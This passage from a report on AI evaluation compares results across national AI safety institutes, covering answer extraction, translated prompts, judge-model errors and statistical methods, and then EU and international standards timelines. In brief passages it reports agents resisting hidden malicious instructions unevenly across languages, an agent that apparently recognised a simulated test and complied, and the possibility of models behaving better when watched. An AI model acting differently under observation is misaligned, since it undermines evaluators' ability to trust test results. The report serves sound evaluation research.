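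The joint evaluations by the UK and the US are even less useful for this purpose. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. But according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on the Anthropic model. Two different tests can give a fuller picture than one, but a difference between their results would not show that either institute had made a mistake.

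### Code and prompts

In the pilot's mathematics test, GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in the UK's and 96.4 percent in the US's.

The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two technical details. One was how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. A program set to match "42", for example, might reject "42 apples". The other was the limit on the length of the model's reasoning, since a model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

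The standard deviation between the three institutes fell from about 3.4 points to 0.9. Three institutes are too few to estimate it reliably, but it clearly fell. Singapore had been testing the same model as the others and would probably have reported a score more than 6 points too low. The uncertainty it calculated from its own results would not have revealed the error.

The reading test, SQuAD2.0, produced larger differences, but the institutes had deliberately used different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 on a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy. Singapore also gave basic instructions but added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US spent more time on its prompt, giving the model detailed instructions and having it reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7. All three scores are valid, but a buyer whose staff will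 type simple questions may care most about the UK score, while a security agency worried about skilled users may care most about the US score. If a test method doesn't specify the prompt, laboratories can follow it correctly and still get scores about 9 points apart.

Prompts mattered less in the cybersecurity strand of the third exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two alternative prompts had no statistically significant effect. The analysis covered only those two prompts and two models, so it is weak evidence that evaluators can choose their own prompts.

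### Translation

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how small wording choices changed the test. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds innocent. In another prompt, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it did not recognise the word as English.

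Even a perfectly translated prompt may not test the same thing in every country. A prompt about reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test whether models help people infringe copyright. Canada's graders pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016, so a model that supplied the text would have done nothing wrong.

Translating tests for agents was harder, because the agents used simulated tools and the translators had to decide how much of the computer code to translate. Sometimes they changed a name in the task but not in the tool that was supposed to look it up, so the tool failed. Such failures can make an agent look safe. One of the two agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's evaluators concluded that the models were probably just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become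 less safe as their Farsi improved.

### Automated graders

Both later exercises used a language model to judge answers and compared its verdicts with those of human graders. In the second exercise, the verdicts differed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. The disagreement rate was above 5 percent in six of the ten languages.

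In the Japanese results, the judge's mistakes were worse than random noise because they all went in one direction. On 400 prompts, human graders found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable. The judge found only 41, all of which the humans had also rejected. A laboratory would therefore have reported a failure rate of 10 percent if it relied on the judge and 20 percent if it relied on people. For the other model, the judge rejected 11 answers and the humans rejected 30. Testing 4,000 prompts would have made the judge's failure rates more precise, but they would still have been too low. Vij and colleagues found that judges often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

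Disagreement was higher in the agent exercise, at 15 to 36 percent for one judge and 23 to 41 percent for the other, depending on the language. It tended to be highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models and tasks were different, so these figures do not prove that judges are worse at grading agents. But a judge that follows a long series of actions has more chances to make mistakes. In some cases, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, and some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task, although humans had failed it for starting.

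Other research gives reason to distrust judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports several studies that used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a study that included Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, agreement between judges and humans averaged 0.49 when they chose the better of two answers, but only 0.31 when they rated answers one at a time. In another, Fu and Liu found that judges assessed the same content inconsistently across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3.

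Human graders are not a perfect standard either. In the second exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu each had a single grader. The graders could also see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them and inflated their agreement with the judge. For this reason, the judges' verdicts were on a separate sheet in the third exercise.

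Evaluators can get different results even after the grading is done. In the third exercise's report, Canada puts one agent's pass rate in English at 57 percent, and France puts it at 60. The difference may come from how each institute handled tasks that nobody could grade, since leaving them out of the total raises the rate.

### Tools, settings and the model's provider

The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia started the cybersecurity strand from a common setup and then changed one setting at a time. Their agents made ten attempts at each hacking puzzle from two collections, Cybench and InterCode. The choice of collection affected the success rate far more than any setting did, so two laboratories' "cyber scores" from different collections would hardly be comparable.

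Temperature, which controls randomness, was the only setting with a significant effect, and only for one model. Seah and colleagues name Model F in their summary but Model E in their detailed results, where Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The detailed results are more convincing because they include a likely explanation for the difference between the models. Model F had additional settings that restricted it to the more probable words, which limited the effect of a high temperature. Two laboratories could therefore report the same temperature and still run a model quite differently if these other settings differed.

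Taking away one of the agents' tools did not significantly affect their success, because they found other ways to run the same commands. But it made them use far more tokens (the units in which models process text), up to 120 times as many for Model F on InterCode. A laboratory with a tight token limit might have seen a large drop in success where these three saw little change. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no benefit here. AISI later found that higher limits do raise agents' measured capability, which suggests that this result does not apply to stronger models.

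Faults in the test environment are a less obvious source of disagreement. In one puzzle, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but a laboratory with a better internet connection might have reported a more capable agent.

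The effect of the model's provider is the least well measured. The pilot's organisers listed hosting, hardware and compressed versions of a model among the things that can change a score, but did not test them separately. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts in slightly different computing environments to see whether this changed the scores. Comparing their scores with Singapore's would have given the most direct evidence, but the exercise's main findings do not include that comparison.

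### When a difference is only chance

Before looking for a cause, evaluators need to know whether two scores differ by more than chance. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 200 questions and it answers 70 percent correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all similar questions, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. A second laboratory asks the same model 200 *different* questions of the same kind and reports 65 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 3.2 × √2 ≈ 4.6 points, so a gap of 5 points is only slightly more than one standard error. Two flawless laboratories would differ by at least that much more than a quarter of the time.

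The calculation changes if both laboratories use the same 200 questions, because neither can have drawn an easier set. It then depends on how many questions they disagree on, since the questions they agree on don't contribute to the difference between their scores. In both cases below, the first laboratory marks 140 answers correct and the second marks 130.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
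|---|---|---|
| Correct only at the first laboratory | 12 | 35 |
| Correct only at the second laboratory | 2 | 25 |
| Difference in scores | 5 points | 5 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Likely explanation | A real difference in how they test | Possibly chance |

In the first case, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about once in 75 times, so the laboratories' code, prompts or grading probably differ. The laboratories can look for the difference in the 14 disputed questions. In the second case, the model's answers vary so much between runs that the laboratories should repeat the test before blaming each other's methods.

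ISED proposes that almost all evaluations report confidence intervals, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from two scores whose intervals overlap. This advice is sensible for separate samples, but when both scores come from the same questions, it can lead readers to miss a real problem, because the intervals around 70 and 65 percent overlap heavily in both columns of the table.

In the pilot's mathematics test, the organisers reported a US score of 96.4 ± 0.5 and a British score of 94.8 ± 0.6. The ± figures match one standard error for the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. If the scores are treated as separate samples, they differ by about two standard errors. But the institutes used the same questions, so the standard error of the difference is probably smaller, and a small real difference probably remained after the debugging.

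### Two meanings of accuracy

Whether the choice of questions counts as a source of error depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

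If a model answers the same 140 of 200 questions correctly every time, its benchmark accuracy is 70 percent, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 3.2 points, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder, and running the test ten times would not reduce that error. If the model instead has a 70 percent chance of getting each question right, ten runs would reduce the standard error of both quantities to about 1 point. Real models fall between these two cases. In the cybersecurity strand, about half of the InterCode puzzles had both successes and failures across the ten attempts.

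According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the usual formula overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions) but is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions in general). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is better for checking whether two laboratories agree, because its uncertainty excludes chance in the selection of questions. A government assessing what a model can do usually needs generalized accuracy. The results in a foreign report could therefore be reproducible but give little indication of how well the model will answer questions from people in the importing country.

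NIST also recommends a statistical technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form it assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty,

where *p* is the probability that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly. A model with an ability of 1 would have a 73 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50 percent chance on a question of difficulty 1. The software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results.

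Keller and colleagues tried this technique on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the ordinary average, with narrower confidence intervals. It also identified unusually hard questions, which can help evaluators find faulty ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the question writers' judgments of difficulty had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

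The technique can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions. Laboratories comparing results on the table task would therefore gain most from using the same questions, while on the argument task they would have more reason to repeat each question.

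An evaluator could add a term for the laboratory to the same equation to estimate the spread between laboratories, as ISO 5725 does, while allowing for the difficulty of the questions each one used. But this could not correct a mistake that all the laboratories share. If they all used the lenient judge from the Japanese test, they would agree closely on a failure rate that was half what it should be.

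### When the model changes

Laboratories that test a commercial AI model a month apart might get different results because the system changed between tests, even though its name did not. Evaluators often reach the model through its developer's servers, and the developer can update it or change its safety filters without telling them. Chemistry laboratories can avoid this problem by testing samples from the same bottle of water.

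The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by using models with open weights. Evaluators can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing a digital fingerprint of the files. They cannot do this for a model on someone else's servers, so they depend on the developer to keep one version available and say honestly which version it is. Each laboratory could partly check this by asking the same small set of control questions at the beginning and end of its test. A clear change in the answers would suggest that the model had changed, though a small update might go unnoticed.

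A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated. One agreed to create a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, describing this as an exercise and warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. If it would have refused a real application, the test made it look more dangerous than it was. An agent could also behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is watching.

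Making laboratories' procedures identical, as is usually advised, could hide a model's reaction to the test itself. If one laboratory has realistic tools and another has crude ones, their disagreement may be the only sign of that reaction. If both used crude tools, they would probably agree. Evaluators would learn more by deliberately varying the realism and checking whether the results change.

### When evaluators keep the test secret

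Publishing a test is the easiest way to let others check a result, but evaluators have good reasons to withhold dangerous material and many ordinary questions. ISED warns that withholding only a small part of an ordinary question set is not enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

When evaluators share sensitive material only with trusted partners, ISED wants them to give the public at least enough information to understand the result, such as how they built and checked the dataset, a general description of it, and perhaps some invented examples. The developer may also need details of any weaknesses so it can fix them.

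This is a reasonable compromise for safety, but the public version is not enough to reproduce a result. Readers can tell from a description whether a test was sensible, but not whether the software extracted the answers correctly, which is what went wrong in the pilot. The institutes found that error only because they exchanged code and logs and read transcripts together. Countries outside the Network, including Germany and India, would have to negotiate that kind of access or accept the result without checking it.

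Secrecy also makes agreement harder to measure. If every country keeps its own questions secret, laboratories must again compare results from separate samples of questions. With scores around 70 percent, each laboratory would need about 650 questions to reduce the 95 percent margin of error on the difference to 5 percentage points. Writing that many good questions would be expensive for many dangerous subjects. A group of institutes could instead share a modest set of questions under strict controls and keep the rest private.

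NIST's AITE programme, announced in July 2026, is more centralised. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers contribute datasets that developers cannot see, and NIST tests models on them using common measures and scoring. This should make scores comparable between models and reduce the risk that developers train models on the test data. But because only one laboratory does the testing, an error like Singapore's would affect every model in the programme, with no second laboratory to catch it.

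### What one country would need to see from another

If Australia wanted to rely on British tests of how well new models can carry out cyberattacks, using the same written procedure would not be enough, as the pilot demonstrated. The two institutes would first each have to test the same fixed version of a model without seeing the other's results. The pilot's organisers suggested registering the method in advance, which would also stop either side from adjusting its settings until the scores matched.

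They would need to decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept. With a limit of 3 points, the pilot's mathematics test would have failed before debugging, when the largest gap was 6.5 points, and passed afterwards, when it was 1.6. The first result is the relevant one for a country that plans to accept reports without checking the code behind them. Agreement reached after both sides have corrected their software shows that the method can work, but they would need to test another model to show that it works without such corrections.

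Where a judge model does the grading, each institute should also compare the model's verdicts with those of several people who cannot see them. The comparison has to count harmful answers the judge missed separately from harmless ones it flagged, since a judge that misses half of the harmful answers may still agree with people about 90 percent of the time. The countries would have to repeat the whole exercise now and then, because a method that worked for one generation of models may fail for the next. Even if the countries agreed perfectly on a score, each would still have to decide what score is acceptable.

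More than two institutes should take part if other countries are to rely on the result. The Network's ten members would be enough to estimate how much results vary between laboratories, but all of them would need to run the models themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the right to publish separately. Their main reason is independence, but measurement is an equally strong reason, since an institute that only grades another's output cannot discover a fault in how the model was run.

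On present evidence, a government could reasonably accept a partner's score on a test with short, exact answers if the partner shares its code and logs. It would have much less reason to accept a pass rate for agents graded by a judge model, especially if the test was in another language. For example, Kenya could not infer from a British result in English how the same agent handles fraud in Kiswahili, which was among the languages where the joint exercise's automated judges were least reliable.

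## Can consensus standards keep pace, and who decides what they say?

No standards committee can keep up with what the most advanced models can do. ISO/IEC's overview of how to test AI systems took nearly four years, and the EU has postponed part of the AI Act partly because most of its supporting standards are late. But much of what belongs in a standard changes more slowly than the models. Attempts to speed up the work tend to give more influence to whoever writes the early drafts.

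### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC project begins when national standards bodies vote to accept a proposal. A working group of experts then writes the text, and the committee comments on it. The next version, called a draft International Standard, needs approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote, as does the final draft (ISO, 2025). The whole process is usually scheduled to take about three years. A technical specification skips the draft International Standard stage, so it should be quicker.

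ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the overview of AI testing, is a technical specification, but it took 44 months from registration to publication. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831*, which lists the project under what appears to be an earlier number, dates its first stage to 7 January 2022. Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD TS 42119-2* gives the registration and committee draft dates. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) gives the dates of the final vote, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) gives the publication date.

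| Stage | Usual time | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the proposal | About 3 months | Project registered on 21 February 2022 |
| Working group writes the text | About a year | 34 months |
| Committee draft | 2 to 4 months for comments | Ballot opened on 23 December 2024 |
| Draft International Standard | 3-month vote | Not needed |
| Final draft | 2-month vote | 9 June to 4 August 2025 |
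| Publication | A month or two | 3 November 2025 |

The working group's 34 months made up more than three-quarters of the total, while the final vote took eight weeks, so shorter votes would have saved little time. This is only one project, and others may go faster, but SC 42 has a lot of work to get through. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, counted 48 SC 42 documents in development in July 2026.

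### What goes out of date

METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. If this rate continues, a horizon of *H* hours will grow in *t* months to

*H* × 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup> hours.

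At that rate, the horizon would double about twelve times in 44 months, growing by a factor of more than 4,000. A forecast that far ahead is unreliable, but even during an eight-week final vote the horizon would grow by about 40 percent. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software. An airport's knife detector does not become twice as capable every few months, so a three-year-old standard may still suit it well.

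Suppose a committee wants a hard test for agents that can do one-hour tasks, so it fills the standard with tasks that take a person eight hours. The length of task that agents can do would have to double three times to reach eight hours, which would take about 11 months. The best models would then complete half of these tasks, probably before the committee had voted on the text. A standard that includes a named benchmark, a limit on computation or a list of known attacks has the same weakness.

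A rule for choosing the tasks would last longer. The committee could require tasks hard enough that the model fails at least a fifth of them, and have the evaluator report how long people need for each one. Formulas also last, since laboratories will still calculate the share of missed knives the same way in ten years. Rules that require evaluators to keep final test questions separate, record the model's version and state the uncertainty of a result also last.

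Bisconti and Galisai suggest a similar solution for security testing. A standard could require testers to keep a library of simulated threats and update it periodically, without listing the threats itself. They also want standards to specify which changes to a system require a formal reassessment and which a company can just monitor.

Some procedures go out of date, though. Reading transcripts is good practice when an agent works for an hour. METR found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, and an agent working on such a task may produce more text than anyone has time to read. If a standard required a person to review every step, reviewers could find it impossible to follow, or could manage it only by skimming.

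### The European timetable

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. By April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

The Commission then replaced its request with one that matched the final text of the Act. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's research service.

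In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21, the European AI committee, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft's public enquiry had a positive outcome, they could skip the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

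The one requested standard published so far is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC released in July 2026. It covers only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, although CEN-CENELEC wrote at the time, "This standard changes everything." The table combines Luxembourg's list with catalogue entries from the German standards organisation, DIN (2026), and from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

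| Area of the request | JTC 21 document | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
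| Accuracy and robustness | Includes prEN 18281, on computer vision | In development |
| Datasets, including bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026, among them reports on data governance and environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The Commission has cited only one of them, EN 18286, for the AI Act, so only that standard gives companies a presumption of conformity. Most of the other standards planned for the Act will miss the target of late 2026.

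The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, citing late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
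|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if standards are still missing. For example, if CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on the listed date of 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about three months left to adapt. The Commission's request also expires before then, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it.

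Meanwhile the workload is growing. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should also request documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. These documents have to build on harmonised standards, most of which JTC 21 has not finished.

### Attempts to go faster

Technical specifications save time mainly on voting, but ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 lost its time in the working group.

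NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to help at that earlier stage by giving a committee a fairly complete text that draws on comments from interested people. As an illustration, if such a text had halved the working group's 34 months, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 would have taken 27 months instead of 44. NIST's zero draft on testing has not yet led to a standard, so its effect on the timetable is unknown.

The Commission could also write the missing rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt "common specifications" if, for example, standards are late or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. A system that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, as it would with a harmonised standard. In April 2025, a spokesperson said the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if standards were not ready (Kroet, 2025). But in July 2026, the Omnibus listed common specifications among the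 delayed documents. The Commission may have found that it needs the same agreed methods and metrics that the committees lack.

Codes of practice have been quicker than standards. The code for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, less than a year after the AI Act entered into force. By October 2026 the Commission still had not requested standards for these models, and it directed developers to the code. But signing the code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited. So far, the EU has been able to produce guidance quickly, but not guidance with strong legal effect, which takes longer.

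### Who sits in the committees

Every member country has one vote in SC 42, while CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in formal votes. In both systems, a national standards body decides its position with the help of a national committee, such as Luxembourg's, which has 28 delegates for AI. Companies, universities, public authorities and charities can usually apply to join these committees. The work is unpaid, so experts need an employer who will cover their time and travel, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity.

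The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21. It reported in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials attend as observers and advise on the law but do not draft the standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission has also decided to use its own staff for the final check of the AI Act standards, although it has relied on outside consultants for other laws.

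The reply answers a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Observatory argues that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and that the public has a right to know who employs the experts. It relies on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Observatory reasons that if the standards are law, the people who write them should have to follow openness rules similar to those for other EU rule-makers. It wants the committees to publish their minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and consultants to disclose their clients.

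An underlying concern is who settles questions of rights. For example, Parliament left open which measure of bias should apply to recruitment software. If JTC 21 makes that choice, unelected people, many of them engineers with no training in discrimination law, will have decided what equal treatment means for thousands of job applicants.

The Commission replied that standardisation is "private", "market driven and consensus-based", and that EU law does not let it interfere with technical content. It added that it reviews a standard before citing it, and that Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which publishes newsletters and runs workshops. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part through EU-recognised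 organisations. One of these, the consumer body ANEC, has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

Either side's claim about balance is hard to check. When the Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission's digital department said it had no documents showing them. The case for openness is easier to assess, because publishing a list of the experts' employers would take little effort and would let outsiders judge the balance for themselves. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

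The emergency measures of October 2025 have strengthened the critics' case. The small drafting group consists of people who were already active, so it can hardly correct an existing imbalance. CEN and CENELEC point out that the working groups still see each draft and that anyone can still comment in the public enquiry. But when they skip the formal vote, they address those comments only in the next version of the standard. A disability group could point out a serious flaw during the enquiry and still see the flawed text published and perhaps cited.

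Cost is a smaller obstacle. ISO (2025) sells ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 for 159 Swiss francs, and DIN charges from €173.40 for the draft on risk management. These prices matter little to a company, but they add up for a charity that follows dozens of documents. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and in its 2025 request the Commission acknowledges that people may ask for access to those on AI.

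### Europe and China

Governments care about the content of standards too, and the EU does not accept international texts automatically. The Commission's request allows JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC standards only if they are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and definitions and with "Union values". In 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness. This kept Europe in control of the text, but JTC 21 had to write more of it.

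China writes its own standards and takes part in the international ones. Its national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654, came out in 2025. The country's cybersecurity standards committee had issued a forerunner in February 2024, with numerical requirements of a kind that ISO/IEC documents leave out. A company had to sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. A state that controls the process can therefore set a pass mark quickly. But "acceptable" includes complying with Chinese rules on political content, and few other countries would want to adopt that part of the test.

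SC 42 first met in Beijing, and China takes part as a full member. Like Luxembourg, it has one vote, so its influence depends more on the experts and proposals it sends. The same is true of the United States, although ANSI, the American standards organisation, runs the committee's secretariat. Singapore's proposal on testing generative AI shows that a much smaller country can also shape the agenda if it brings a tested method.

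### The American case against foreign rules

The US evaluation centre, CAISI, has a mandate to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. NIST also tasks it with representing the country abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The US administration argues that governments should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and that testing and standards should stay voluntary. In its view, foreign rules that go further impose costs on American companies without reducing any demonstrated risk. The administration also sees standards as part of a competition with adversaries, whose systems CAISI examines for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

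Europe's experience gives this argument some support. The EU set a date for its high-risk rules before it had the standards companies needed in order to comply, and the Omnibus acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Defenders of the AI Act can answer that poor timing does not make the rules unnecessary, and that a voluntary agreement does not protect anyone from a developer who declines to sign it.

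Dominance is an odd aim in a system that runs on consensus, because the United States has only one vote in SC 42 and cannot impose a text. It has been most successful when NIST wrote something useful before anyone else did. Other countries mapped their guidance to NIST's risk management framework, and the Network built its testing guide on AI 800-2. Other countries might be less willing to start from NIST's drafts if they came to see them as a way to protect American companies, though there is little sign of that yet.

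### "Super intelligence" and the shared vocabulary

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts, but organisations will have to manage two vocabularies because statutes, state laws and most contracts still use "AI".

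For now, the new label is mostly a nuisance for international alignment. It does not change the definition of an AI system that NIST's framework adapted from international documents. ANSI is a private organisation, so the order does not bind it when it votes in SC 42. But NIST's future drafts may need editing before a committee that works on "artificial intelligence" can use them. Foreign readers may also think a document on "SI risk" concerns only systems far more capable than people, which is what researchers usually mean by superintelligence. In measurement science, NIST's own field, "SI" already stands for the International System of Units.

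Another part of the order could cause a larger problem. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose legislation on a federal definition of "super intelligence" and on the references to AI in existing laws. If Congress adopted a definition that covered different systems, American and international documents would no longer describe the same ones. Countries that have mapped their guidance to NIST's framework would have to compare the definitions again before relying on the tables.
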